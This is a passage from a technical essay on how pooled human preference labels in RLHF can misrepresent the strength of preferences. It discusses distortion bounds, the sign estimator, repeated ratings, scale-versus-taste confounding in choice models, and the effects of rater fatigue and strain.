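This is close to β/2 when β is large, and 2.34 when β is 4.6. The proof constructs a population in which every comparison splits 50–50. For example, at β = 4.6, suppose 18.7 per cent of users value response a at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority picks a over any other response 99 per cent of the time and the majority picks it 39 per cent of the time, which averages 50 per cent. Comparisons between the other responses also split evenly, because each user values them equally. No method can identify a from these labels, even though its average utility is 0.187 and that of the others is 0.081. The ratio of these averages is 2.3, and it approaches 2.34 as the majority's utility for the other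 responses shrinks from 0.1 towards zero.

The bound equals the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and β, so it measures how far the curve is from a straight line. If choice probability were linear in the utility difference, the average probability would give the average difference, and pooling would do no harm. When β is small, people choose almost at random and their choice probabilities stay on the nearly straight middle of the curve, so the bound falls towards 1. Noisy choosers are therefore better for measuring a population's average utility, although it takes many more of them.

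The table compares the guarantees at β = 4.6. The last column applies when the developer limits how far the trained model may drift from the starting model.

| Method | Distortion without a limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least 2.34 | At least 2.34 |
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| Standard reward training | Above 2.34, at most 5.5 | Can grow exponentially with β |

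Nash learning does not assign scores. Its goal is a model whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other model within the permitted drift. The model with the highest average utility is one of these, and winning at least half the time against it limits how much better it can be. Standard training has no such safeguard, and without a limit on drift its distortion is at least roughly β when β is large, which is twice the best possible guarantee.

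In the exponential case, most users like response c best and get a little value from a, while a tiny minority likes only b. Nearly all comparisons involve c, which almost always wins, but the minority's votes let b beat it slightly more often than a does, so the reward model scores b above a. If the starting model almost never produces c and training has to keep the model close to where it started, training can only trade a off against b, and it favours b, which hardly anyone likes.

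Gölz and colleagues call 2.34 "a quite reasonable worst-case guarantee", and the populations that reach these bounds are artificial. They also say the problem would go away if a developer could observe one person making each comparison many times, because Bradley–Terry training would then recover that person's utilities. So inconsistency within a person can provide information about preference strength that single answers pooled from different people cannot.

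### Decisive raters count for less

Aouad and colleagues describe the same bias in terms of how much influence each rater has. In their model, each response has numerical features, such as the activations in a language model's last hidden layer. Each rater has a list of weights w, and her utility difference for a pair of responses is w·x, where x lists the differences between their features. The developer wants the average utility, whose weights are the average of w across raters.

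Pooled training instead finds a single set of weights ŵ for which

average of x σ(ŵ·x) = average of x σ(w·x),

where the left side averages over pairs and the right side over both pairs and raters. If the feature differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, an identity called Stein's lemma says that the average of x σ(w·x) over pairs is Cw times the average slope σ′(w·x), where C is the covariance matrix of the features. The matrix appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

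ŵ proportional to the average over raters of k(w) × w,

where k(w) is the average of σ′(w·x) over pairs. The slope of the logistic curve at choice probability p is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a rater who is torn between two answers and 0.01 for one who picks the same answer 99 times in 100. Training therefore gives more weight to the utilities of hesitant raters and less to those of decisive ones.

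Aouad and colleagues go further and say that, in the limit, training ignores the users who care most. This looks like a mistake. As a rater's utilities grow, k(w) shrinks in the same proportion, so k(w) × w levels off instead of falling to zero. For example, a rater whose utility differences have a standard deviation of 10 has about 1.9 times the influence of a like-minded rater whose differences have a standard deviation of 1, whereas in a true average she would have ten times the influence. Decisive raters still have influence, but beyond a certain point stronger preferences don't increase it. Likewise, in the table of examples, the share for A was the same whether the minority was at −10 or at −100.

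### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues' remedy, the sign estimator, assumes that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. For every rater who likes A more than average by some amount, another likes it less by the same amount. If the average utility difference between A and B is zero, the raters who lean towards A balance those who lean equally far towards B, and A's share of the pooled labels is exactly one half. That share rises with the average difference in A's favour, so A wins more than half the labels exactly when its average utility is higher.

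The estimator therefore chooses scores that put the winner ahead in as many labels as possible. This replaces the usual loss, which penalises wrong predictions more heavily the more confident they are and also fits the sizes of the vote shares. Counting correct labels gives a step-shaped loss that is hard to minimise, so in practice Aouad and colleagues use a smooth curve that they make steeper as training proceeds. The method doesn't require records of which rater gave which label, but it needs a lot of data. The guaranteed error falls only with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving it takes about eight times as many.

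Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini, given a summary of those answers, estimated how likely the person was to prefer each response in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a set of weights to each simulated person, treated these as the truth, and drew random labels from them. Standard training disagreed with the population's average utility about which response was better on 12 per cent of pairs, compared with 8 per cent for the sign estimator. The angle between the estimated weights and the true average weights was 63 degrees with standard training and 41 degrees with the sign estimator. When the researchers exaggerated the differences between people, the gap in disagreement rates widened, with 18.2 per cent for standard training and 11.2 per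 cent for the sign estimator.

The simulated people were not perfectly symmetric, so the method tolerates some violations of symmetry. However, the test measures how well each method recovers weights implied by a language model's guesses, and those guesses may make people seem more alike than they are. On average, two randomly chosen simulated people differed by only 10 percentage points in how likely they were to prefer an answer.

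In the 70/30 example, the sign estimator would fail, as standard training does. Opinion is skewed, with a mild majority 3.3 units above the average and an intense minority 7.7 units below it, so the majority's choice has the lower average utility. Arguments about intensity often concern this kind of population.

In general, the sign estimator recovers only the order of the responses by average utility. When utilities are weighted sums of features, it also recovers the direction of the average weights, meaning how much one feature matters relative to another, but not the overall size of the utility differences. It estimates relative importance from the pairs where the majority changes sides, much as a stochastic midpoint comes from equal frequencies. It does not use the size of the majority, which the argument from disagreement to intensity depends on.

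### Asking the same rater twice

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can use anonymous labels alone to recover even the order of responses by average utility in every population. Developers must either assume something about the population, as the sign estimator requires, or collect more information about the raters. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out what different kinds of extra information would reveal.

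They point out that an even split has at least three possible explanations. Every rater may be choosing at random, half may always choose A and half always B, or nobody may have a preference and raters may answer only because the form has no option for "neither". Anonymous forced choices don't show which explanation, or what mixture of them, is correct. The right response differs in each case. A developer might average out the random choices in the first, give the two groups different answers in the second, and ask the raters a better question in the third.

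Adding a "neither" button reveals how many raters have no preference. To separate the other two explanations, the same raters have to answer again. Count A as +1 and B as −1, and let m be the average of the answers that a rater would give if she repeated a comparison indefinitely. The variance of m across raters, which Saravanan and colleagues call τ, measures lasting disagreement. They prove that

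(chance that two raters differ) − (chance that one rater differs from herself) = τ/2.

In the invented data from the first section, raters chose A in 12 of 16 labels on each pair. On one pair, all four raters chose A three times out of four, so two answers differ with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375 whether they come from one rater or two, and τ is zero. On the other pair, three raters always chose A and one always chose B. The answers of two raters drawn at random, with repeats allowed, still differ with probability 0.375, but each rater always gives the same answer, so τ is 0.75.

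The formula requires a rater's repeated answers to be independent once her settled tendencies are accounted for. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, noise will look like lasting disagreement. Repeating a mistake has the same effect, and in Shubatt and Yang's experiment people repeated their errors on hard phone-plan problems more often than chance would explain. Saravanan and colleagues tested their methods only on simulated data that met their assumptions.

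Even a perfect measurement of τ reveals little about how strongly people disagree. τ is 0.97 if half the raters are at +5 and half at −5, and 1 if they are at +50 and −50. Repeats show that the two camps exist, but τ is too saturated in both cases to show how much their members care.

Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to correct the pooled share, adding a term that depends on how much utility differences vary between people. If half the raters have a utility difference of +4 and half have 0, the average is 2, which on its own predicts a share of 88 per cent for A. The corrected prediction is 72 per cent, close to the true 74. But this approximation only suits modest disagreement. In the 70/30 example it predicts 95 per cent when the true share is 51, even if the developer knows the variance exactly.

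They also describe an exact method, which needs a panel with one member of each type of user. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds that a rater chooses A are e^d. Multiplying the odds across the panel gives

(chance that all choose A) / (chance that all choose B) = e^(sum of d),

so the frequencies of the two kinds of unanimous verdict reveal the total utility difference. A panel of ten, with seven members at +1 and three at −10, has a total of −23. If its members ever agree, they will almost certainly agree on B, which is the right answer. But they will agree only about once in 10,000 attempts, and a unanimous vote for A is so rare that nobody could measure the ratio. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, any method that trains the language model directly and is certain to find the best model in the long run must discard every split vote. For such methods,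 all the usable information about average utility is in the agreements.

### Rankings of three and the number of preferences

A developer might want to know the full mix of preferences in a population, not only the average. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that binary comparisons can't identify this mix when each user supplies limited data, even with infinitely many users. Rankings of three or more responses can identify it, even if the rankings are incomplete.

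Rankings can distinguish indifference from strong but opposed preferences where pooled pairwise comparisons cannot, because a ranking links several judgements by the same person. For example, in one population nobody has any preference among responses a, b and c. In another, half the people strongly prefer a to b and b to c, and the other half have the reverse order. If each person makes one comparison, every pair splits evenly in both populations. If each person ranks all three responses, the first population produces all six orders equally often, while the second produces almost only a-b-c and c-b-a.

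Chidambaram and colleagues develop a training method that sorts raters into types and fits a language model to each type. To get a single model for everyone, they minimise the largest regret of any type, where regret is how much worse off a type is than it could have been. This protects minorities better than a pooled vote does, but it does not aim to maximise average utility.

Economists have worked on a related question, which is how many distinct preferences a set of inconsistent choices contains once one allows for mistakes. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, proposes choosing the number of preferences k that minimises

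k + λ × (number of choices that the best k preferences leave unexplained).

Each additional preference ranking has to account for at least 1/λ choices that would otherwise count as errors. The idea is that people with a different preference depart from the majority in a consistent way, so one additional ranking accounts for many of their choices, while errors are scattered and would take many additional rankings to account for.

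Liang applies the method to purchases of six kinds of milk by 500 Danish households. One preference leaves 179 households unexplained, two leave 79, and five are needed to explain them all. If about 5 per cent of purchases are mistakes, the method selects three preferences, and the fourth and fifth probably reflect noise. Liang proves that the method finds the right number of preferences in large samples if errors are rare and the preferences differ clearly enough in the data. With five preferences, for example, the proof requires an error rate below about 10 per cent.

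The method is of little use for ordinary reward-model data. Any choice between two responses agrees with either a given ranking or its reverse, so two opposite rankings can explain every possible set of pairwise labels. The method will therefore never find more than two kinds of rater, however many there are. Finding more would require choices among three or more responses, as in Chidambaram and colleagues' result. Liang also treats preferences as rankings without strengths, so the method can count the groups of raters but cannot measure how much their members care.

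### When disagreement does carry intensity

Disagreement between raters indicates how strong their preference is if they share the same utilities and their noise is independent. Asking ten people once is then equivalent to asking one person ten times, and the share of raters who choose an answer measures their common utility difference just as well as one rater's repeated choices would. These assumptions are most plausible when raters want the same thing and differ only in what they notice, such as when they check which of two answers contains an arithmetic mistake.

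A weaker condition is enough to rank preferences by strength. People may have different utilities, provided that their deviations from the average utility difference have the same distribution for every pair. The pooled share then depends only on the average utility difference and rises with it. Variation in taste acts as additional noise, so the population behaves like a single Fechnerian chooser with a flatter link function.

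That condition is unlikely to hold across a whole dataset, because opinion is more divided on some subjects than on others. Suppose the difference between two answers about grammar is +1 for every rater, so the better answer wins 73 per cent of the labels. For two answers about abortion, the difference is +8 for half the raters and −4 for the other half. The average difference is 2, twice as large as for grammar, but the better answer wins only 51 per cent of the labels. Ranking the two pairs by vote share would wrongly put the grammar pair first.

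A developer can check the stronger condition by having a sample of raters repeat some comparisons. If two raters disagree about as often as one rater disagrees with herself, there is little lasting disagreement, and the developer can use the pooled share as an individual's choice probability. In the study of response similarity from the first section, however, annotators disagreed more with one another than with themselves. For preferences between chatbot answers, the developer would have to run the check separately for each kind of prompt, since a low average level of lasting disagreement across the dataset could hide a few subjects on which raters are deeply and permanently divided.

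## Noisy and tired raters

Suppose two raters find answer A better than answer B by 1 unit of utility. The first has a noise scale of 1, and the second, who reads more carefully, has a noise scale of 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first picks A 73 per cent of the time and the second 88 per cent. Their log-odds are 1 and 2, so the second rater seems to care twice as much, although the utility differences are equal. The argument's fourth premise, that all raters have the same noise scale throughout their work, excludes such cases.

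Repeating the comparison would not expose the mistake, because choice frequencies fix only the ratio of the utility difference to the noise scale.

### Scale and taste

Comparing several kinds of improvement narrows the possibilities a little. The table shows three invented raters' log-odds of choosing the more accurate of two answers, and of choosing the clearer of two answers.

| Rater | More accurate answer | Clearer answer |
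|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Second | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Third | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The third rater must have different tastes from the other two, because the gain in accuracy matters ten times as much to her as the gain in clarity, but only twice as much to them. Noise can't explain the difference, since it divides both of a rater's log-odds by the same number. The second rater's log-odds are double the first's in both columns, either because she has half the noise or because she cares twice as much about everything.

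Econometricians call this the confounding of scale and taste. Their "scale" is the inverse of the noise scale, so "precision" is a clearer word. In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test for comparing two groups. The researcher estimates how heavily each group weighs each attribute and plots one group's weights against the other's. If the groups have the same tastes and differ only in noise, the points lie on a straight line through zero, and its slope is the ratio of their precisions. Points scattered away from the line show that tastes differ, but a straight line doesn't prove that only noise differs, because a group that cared proportionally more about every attribute would produce the same line.

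Later researchers tried to separate the two within a single population. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, give person n the attribute weights

s(n)w + γh(n) + (1 − γ)s(n)h(n),

where w is the average person's weights, s(n) is the person's precision, and h(n) is the person's own departure from average tastes. The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines how far precision also multiplies that departure. They assumed a bell curve for tastes and a lognormal distribution for precision, which keeps it positive and allows a long upper tail.

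Fiebig and colleagues fitted the model to ten surveys about medical tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. In all ten, models that let precision vary between people beat the usual model, which lets only tastes vary, on two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. They did so mainly by accounting for people at the extremes, such as those who nearly always followed a single attribute and those who seemed to answer almost at random. In a survey about cervical smear tests, someone one standard deviation above the middle had an estimated precision about six times that of someone one standard deviation below it. Varying precision accounted for more of the improvement in the surveys about medical tests and phones than in the others, and Fiebig and colleagues tentatively suggest that noise differs more between people when the choice is complex. This may also apply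 to choosing between two long chatbot answers, which is complex too.

### Why a better fit does not separate them

In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose argue that such results don't show that noise varies. A person's precision and tastes enter the model only as a product, so researchers can estimate only how that product varies across people. A model with a separate term for precision may fit better simply because multiplying two random quantities allows a more flexible distribution.

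They show this with a Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. The table gives each model's log-likelihood, a measure of fit in which less negative values are better.

| Model | Bell-curve tastes | Lognormal tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated tastes, same precision for everyone | −9,654.0 | −9,326.7 |
| Uncorrelated tastes, varying precision | −9,367.5 | −9,326.5 |
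| Correlated tastes, varying precision | −9,347.3 | −9,323.9 |

The apparent strength of the evidence that people differ in noise depends on the assumed distribution of tastes. In a model with correlated, normally distributed tastes, letting precision vary between people improves the fit by 307 points for one extra parameter. With lognormal tastes, the gain is only 3 points, and Hess and Rose attribute the small remaining differences to simulation error.

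The gain disappears because a lognormal quantity multiplied by another lognormal quantity is still lognormal, so the extra term adds no flexibility. In logarithms the product becomes a sum. Precision therefore adds the same amount, its own variance, to the variance of each sensitivity and to the covariance between them:

variance of log time sensitivity = variance of log precision + variance of log taste for time,

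covariance of the two log sensitivities = variance of log precision + covariance of the two log tastes.

The data determine only the left-hand sides. With two attributes, those are three numbers (two variances and a covariance), while the right-hand sides contain four unknowns. If everyone has the same precision, the estimates for the Danish travellers imply variances of 3.6 for time and 5.4 for cost, with a covariance of 3.3. The model with uncorrelated tastes gives almost the same totals (3.6, 5.6 and 3.4), but 3.4 of each comes from differences in precision. Both models have five parameters and fit equally well, yet in the first the travellers don't differ in noise at all, while in the second noise explains about 95 per cent of the variation in their sensitivity to time.

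Fiebig and colleagues tested their method on 20 simulated versions of the smear-test survey. The true precision spread was 0.890, and the average estimate was 0.891. But the simulated people had exactly the distributions that the model assumed, so the test doesn't answer the objection that nobody knows the distributions of real people's tastes. Fiebig and colleagues themselves note that models of varying tastes and models of varying precision are just different ways of describing how attribute weights vary.

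*Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) explains the same problem through correlations. Suppose that buyers of efficient appliances who respond strongly to rebates also tend to respond strongly to cheap loans, with a correlation of 0.3. Some people may like financial incentives in general, which raises the correlation, while others may prefer rebates because they dislike borrowing, which lowers it. Differences in noise also raise it, since a person with little noise responds strongly to everything. The data show only the total correlation, so a model that allows noise as the only source will attribute all of it to noise.

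They also define noise as the influence on choices of anything the researcher's model leaves out. A rater who reliably prefers answers with a joke will therefore look noisy if the reward model can't detect jokes. Repeating identical comparisons would distinguish her from a careless rater, because only she would give the same verdict each time.

### Extra assumptions and extra data

Developers can separate noise from preference strength by giving every rater the same anchor items, pairs whose utility difference is assumed to be equal for everyone. Suppose an anchor pair differs only in whether a sum is right, and the developer sets that difference at 1 for all raters. If one rater's log-odds on the anchor are 1 and another's are 2, their noise scales are 1 and 0.5. If they then have log-odds of 2 and 1 on some other pair, dividing by their anchor log-odds gives utility differences of 2 and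 0.5. The first rater's preference is therefore four times as strong as the second's, although the raw log-odds differ only by a factor of two.

The result depends entirely on the assumption that raters care equally about the anchor. An accountant may mind a wrong sum more than a poet does, and the method would then treat her concern as low noise and underestimate the strength of her other preferences. Using several anchors of different kinds would make this less likely, but a rater who cared more about all of them would still appear less noisy. The noise on the anchors must also match the noise on the pairs of interest, which is doubtful if the anchors are short and the other answers are long.

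Estimating the noise scale from anchor pairs takes many labels. With 20 judgements of a pair whose true log-odds are 1, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is 0.5, so the estimated noise scale would be nearly useless. With 200 judgements, the standard error falls to 0.16. A developer could spread those 200 judgements over many anchor pairs, as long as no pair is so easy that everyone always gets it right.

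Money can serve as the anchor. If an improvement has log-odds of 2 and a saving of one dollar has log-odds of 0.5, the improvement is worth four dollars to that person, because dividing one by the other cancels the noise. Economists often estimate willingness to pay directly this way. Hess and Train warn that noise still affects the resulting models, because a person's precision is mixed up with her sensitivity to price. Comparing dollar values between people also assumes that a dollar matters equally to each of them.

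Hess and Rose recommend relating noise to something observable, such as a feature of the respondent or the choice task, or measuring it separately with questions about how engaged the respondent was. For raters, natural choices would be the time of day or the number of labels already completed. A caution from Hess and Train also applies here. If specialists have higher precision, some of the apparent difference may come from their caring more about the answers.

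### Adding up raters in units of noise

A developer has to combine raters' verdicts even without asking how much each rater cares. Suppose a steady rater prefers A by 1 with a noise scale of 0.5, and a distracted rater prefers B by 1.5 with a noise scale of 1.5. Their average utility favours B by 0.25. Dividing each preference by the rater's noise scale gives 2 for A and 1 for B, so the average then favours A by 0.5. Pooling many labels from each rater also favours A, with 57.5 per cent of the vote. A wins in both of these calculations because the steady rater's noise is smaller. Averaging utilities in noise units multiplies each rater's utilities by her precision.

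Some economists think this weighting is right. Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881 that the smallest improvement a person can notice should count equally for everyone. Argenziano and Gilboa defend his proposal in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (2018). Psychologists define the just-noticeable difference as the smallest change that a person detects with some fixed probability, usually 75 per cent. Under the logistic curve this corresponds to a utility difference of 1.10 times the noise scale, so counting just-noticeable differences is the same as measuring utility in units of noise, apart from a constant factor. On this view, the second rater at the start of the section does care twice as much as the first, because the gap between A and B is 1.8 noticeable steps for the second rater and 0.9 for the first.

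Argenziano and Gilboa start from an observation by Luce. A person who likes sugar can't tell one grain in her coffee from none, or two grains from one, and so on, but she can certainly tell a full spoonful from none. Her indifference is therefore not transitive. Luce modelled this by saying that she strictly prefers x to y only when

u(x) − u(y) > δ,

where δ is her threshold. With the threshold fixed, any two utility functions that describe the same person must agree on the number of thresholds between two options, although they may differ within a single step. This gives each person a unit without any need for questions about gambles or money.

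Argenziano and Gilboa use an axiom called Consistency to compare units between people. Under this axiom, when a change affects only one person, society should prefer the change exactly when that person does. If she can't tell the difference, society should be indifferent too. A change worth one threshold to Ann is then also worth one threshold to society, and the same holds for Bob, so their thresholds count equally. Argenziano and Gilboa prove that, under this axiom, society must also add people's utilities, each divided by that person's threshold.

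The weights agree with some common moral judgements. Most people would give a disabled driver the parking space nearer to a shop, because a disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres and a healthy driver may not notice them at all. A rich person barely notices losing $100, but a poor person would feel it. Similarly, a user who can't tell two tones of voice apart probably has little at stake in the choice between them.

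Critics of this approach include Kenneth Arrow, R. Duncan Luce and Amartya Sen. A person can notice a difference without being affected by it. A doctor may spot a small error in dosing advice that a patient misses, but it is the patient who takes the drug. Raters judging other people's conversations are in the doctor's position at best. Their sensitivity reflects training and attention, and a developer can learn little from it about how much the answer matters to the user.

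The approach also implies that a rater's preferences matter less when she is tired. If her noise scale doubles during an afternoon, every gap between answers contains half as many noticeable steps as in the morning, even though the answers do just as much good or harm. A defender could reasonably reply that only a rested person's threshold should count, but the developer would then need to measure how tired each rater was and could no longer use raw choice frequencies as the unit.

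Alexandrie (2023), in *Two impossibility results for social choice under individual indifference intransitivity*, raises a difficulty with Consistency. Suppose one change would improve Ann's situation by 0.6 of a threshold and another would improve Bob's by the same amount. Neither person would notice, so Consistency makes society indifferent to each change. But the two changes add up to 1.2 thresholds, more than society's threshold of 1, so society prefers the combined change. It seems natural to require that society be indifferent to both changes together if it is indifferent to each, but Alexandrie proves that no version of the approach can satisfy both this condition and Consistency. Consistency is also incompatible with the rule that society should prefer whatever a majority prefers when nobody prefers the opposite.

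A developer could avoid the conflict by giving society no threshold, since a computer can add 0.6 and 0.6. But the proof relies on society's threshold to equate Ann's unit with Bob's, so a developer who drops the threshold also loses that justification for the units. Equating the units is then a proposal about fairness that people may accept or reject. It is a possible convention for users judging answers to their own questions, but a poor one for hired raters.

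### What an equal noise scale means

Wilcox shows that "the same noise scale" has no fixed meaning for two raters until someone has chosen a unit for each person's utility, so assuming equal noise is not enough to make their choice frequencies comparable. For example, suppose Bob and Anne each choose between £100 for certain and an even chance of £50 or £150. Bob is somewhat averse to risk, with a utility of 2√z for z pounds, and Anne is more averse, with a utility of −2/√z, so Anne should be more likely to take the safe £100.

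On these scales, the safe option leads by 0.68 for Bob and only 0.023 for Anne. If both have a noise scale of 1, Bob chooses it 66 per cent of the time and Anne 51 per cent, the reverse of what their attitudes to risk suggest. This is because Anne's utilities happen to lie in a much narrower range. Multiplying them all by 100 would change the prediction without changing any of her preferences.

Wilcox's own model, which divides differences by the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes, restores the expected order. The safe option's lead becomes 0.07 for Bob and 0.19 for Anne. With noise equal to a tenth of that gap for both, Bob takes the safe option 66 per cent of the time and Anne 87 per cent. A developer could give raters a common unit in the same way, by treating the gap between the best and worst of several responses as equal for everyone. Like an anchor item, this relies on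 an assumption that raters' choices can't confirm. It would also hide the difference between a rater who finds all the responses about equally good and one who finds the worst one dangerous.

### Noise that grows and attention that lapses

Comparing preferences within one rater avoids having to choose whose unit to use, but only while her noise stays constant. Suppose her noise scale is 1 in the morning and 2 by late afternoon. When two answers differ in utility by 1, she picks the better one 73 per cent of the time in the morning and 62 per cent in the afternoon. When they differ by 2, she picks the better one 73 per cent of the time in the afternoon, the same rate as for a difference of 1 in the morning. If a developer put all the medical questions last, her medical preferences would look half as strong as they are.

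A tired rater may also stop reading now and then and click at random. If she does this on a share ℓ of comparisons, she picks the better answer with probability

(1 − ℓ)σ(d) + ℓ/2,

where σ is the logistic curve and d is the utility difference in units of her ordinary noise. However large d becomes, the probability can't exceed 1 − ℓ/2. With 10 per cent lapses the limit is 95 per cent, so the log-odds never exceed ln 19, or 2.9.

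| True difference | Inferred with 1% lapses | Inferred with 10% lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 3.76 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 5.23 | 2.94 |

More noise shrinks all log-odds by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. Lapses hardly affect weak preferences but compress strong ones. With 10 per cent lapses, a preference eight times as strong as another looks only 3.3 times as strong. Lapses also make the just-noticeable difference seem larger, by an amount that depends on the criterion used to define it. Compared with an otherwise identical rater who never lapses, a rater with 10 per cent lapses seems to have a just-noticeable difference 14 per cent larger when the criterion is 75 per cent correct, and 63 per cent larger when it is 94 per cent.

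*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* accounted for lapses by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random. This stops a few careless clicks from pulling down the estimate of a strong preference, but it can't recover precise values near the model's limit of 95 per cent. An observed frequency of 93 per cent gives a corrected difference of 3.8, while 94 per cent gives 4.5 and 95 per cent gives an infinite difference.

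The correction also requires the right lapse rate, which may vary between raters and over a shift. Researchers can estimate it from comparisons with an obvious answer, since a rater who clicks at random gets half of them wrong. But if a rater gets 5 of 100 wrong, the 95 per cent interval for her lapse rate runs from about 3 to 23 per cent, so the limit on her log-odds could be anywhere from 4.1 down to 2.1.

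### Evidence on fatigue and learning

Research on whether people's answers become noisier as they answer more questions comes mostly from stated-choice surveys, which ask each person to choose repeatedly between hypothetical journeys, products or services. Bradley and Daly (1994) allowed the precision of answers to differ between early and late questions and found that it fell significantly as the survey went on. Their article became the standard reference for respondent fatigue, although its analysis of fatigue used a single dataset.

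*Learning and Fatigue During Choice Experiments* (Savage and Waldman, 2008) compared postal and online answers to questions about high-speed internet service. The postal group stayed equally consistent throughout, while the quality of the online group's answers declined. People filling in a paper form may have taken breaks, or the two surveys may have drawn different kinds of people. The online result is more relevant to raters, who also work on a screen.

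*Not Bored Yet* (Hess, Hensher and Daly, 2012) repeated the analysis on several newer surveys and found no clear downward trend in precision in any of them. Correcting for the changes in precision that did occur made little difference to the main estimates. But the importance people gave to particular attributes changed from one question to the next. This would be harder for a developer to correct than fatigue, because multiplying all of a rater's late log-odds by one number can't correct a change in what she pays attention to.

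One experiment suggests that longer surveys make answers slightly noisier. Bech, Kjær and Lauridsen (2011) gave 1,053 people either 5, 9 or 17 choices about dental services. People given 17 choices answered somewhat more noisily than those given 5, but they were no more likely to drop out and didn't report being systematically less certain. In a later study, Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015) allowed changes in tastes and noise during the survey to differ between people. Most people's tastes and noise were stable. Nearly all the rest showed both learning and fatigue, as their answers became more consistent at first and less consistent later.

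Averaging across raters can hide such patterns, since one person's learning may cancel out another's fatigue. Learning causes the same problem for a developer as fatigue, but early instead of late, because pairs seen in a rater's first hour look closer than they are.

These surveys have at most a couple of dozen questions, and each question usually shows a short table of attributes. A rater may compare long answers for hours, day after day. The survey evidence suggests that precision doesn't fall sharply within the first twenty judgements, but it is weak evidence about the last hour of a shift. A developer with timestamps could test whether precision falls by then by giving raters the same anchor pairs early and late in their shifts.

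### Strained raters

Tiredness may also change which answer a rater prefers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained psychological strain come to favour answers that comfort the user immediately, validate feelings unconditionally and delay practical advice. The strain might come from rating answers to distressing prompts about abuse or self-harm, or carry over from jobs labelling violent or abusive content, if the same contractors do both.

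Their model treats the effect of strain as a shift in choice probability. Suppose strain affects 20 per cent of the labels on one type of prompt and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer in those cases. The comforting answer's overall share then rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points. If unstrained raters would split evenly, it gets 53 per cent of the choices and a score advantage of 0.12, even though no preference exists.

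Reinforcement learning can enlarge this effect. In the ideal solution, a score advantage multiplies the odds of producing an answer by e raised to the advantage divided by the strength of the penalty for drifting. With a penalty of 0.1, an advantage of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the comforting answer over its rival by 3.3. Actual training may fall well short of the ideal solution, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe their parameter values as illustrations.

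Shared working conditions would also make the labels less informative than their number suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between answers within a group is 0.1, each group's information shrinks by a factor of

1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9,

so the thousand raters are worth about 48 independent ones. The standard error of a 53 per cent share rises from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points. Nobody has measured this correlation among raters of chatbot answers, and it doesn't change the 3-point shift itself. But a developer who treated the thousand labels as independent would be far too confident about small differences in preference strength.

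No one has yet tested the hypothesis with human data. Most documented evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence about preference rating is limited. Only one of their five predictions is directly about raters, namely that their preference for validating answers grows with cumulative exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires companies' private records of who labelled what, and when. The other four are about how finished models behave, which could also differ because of design decisions, system prompts or other training data.

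They also propose a pilot study, which they have not yet run. It would collect five responses to each of 200 prompts from each of three versions of Tülu 3 8B, an open language model, taken from successive stages of training. Software would then measure features such as how early a response validates the user's feelings. The pilot would check whether these measurements are reliable and whether they differ between emotional and neutral prompts. It can't show that human strain caused anything, partly because GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the new comparisons used to train the model.

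A study could separate strain from ordinary fatigue by showing raters the same anchor pairs before and after a distressing batch. More noise would move every pair's split towards 50–50, whereas a shift towards comforting answers would strengthen some preferences and weaken or reverse others. Researchers would have to assign batches at random to show that the distressing batch caused the change. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that such experiments would need ethical review because they could harm participants.

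### What random ordering can and can't correct

The usual precaution against fatigue is to show comparisons in random order, so that no kind of prompt always comes last. The table uses the earlier example of a rater whose noise scale rises from 1 to 2, with half of each pair's labels now coming from the morning and half from the afternoon.

| True difference | Morning log-odds | Afternoon log-odds | Log-odds of the mixed labels |
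|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.61 |

Without random ordering, a pair with a difference of 1 labeled in the morning could tie with a pair twice as strong labeled in the afternoon. Random ordering turns this bias into noise, so the stronger pair ranks higher. A pair may still get more late labels than another by chance, but these imbalances average out over many pairs.

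The mixed log-odds are still too small, by a factor that varies from pair to pair. The strongest preference in the table is four times as strong as the weakest, but the estimate from the mixed labels is only 3.5 times. A mixture of two logistic curves isn't a logistic curve, so the Bradley–Terry formula can't recover the right ratios from the mixed frequencies. Assigning pairs to raters at random has the same benefit and limit when some raters are noisier than others.

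Random ordering helps even less when labels shift in one direction. If strained raters favour comforting answers in the afternoon, mixing the order gives every emotional prompt some afternoon labels. The shift on each prompt is smaller than if the emotional prompts all came last, but it always favours comforting answers, so collecting more labels won't average it out.

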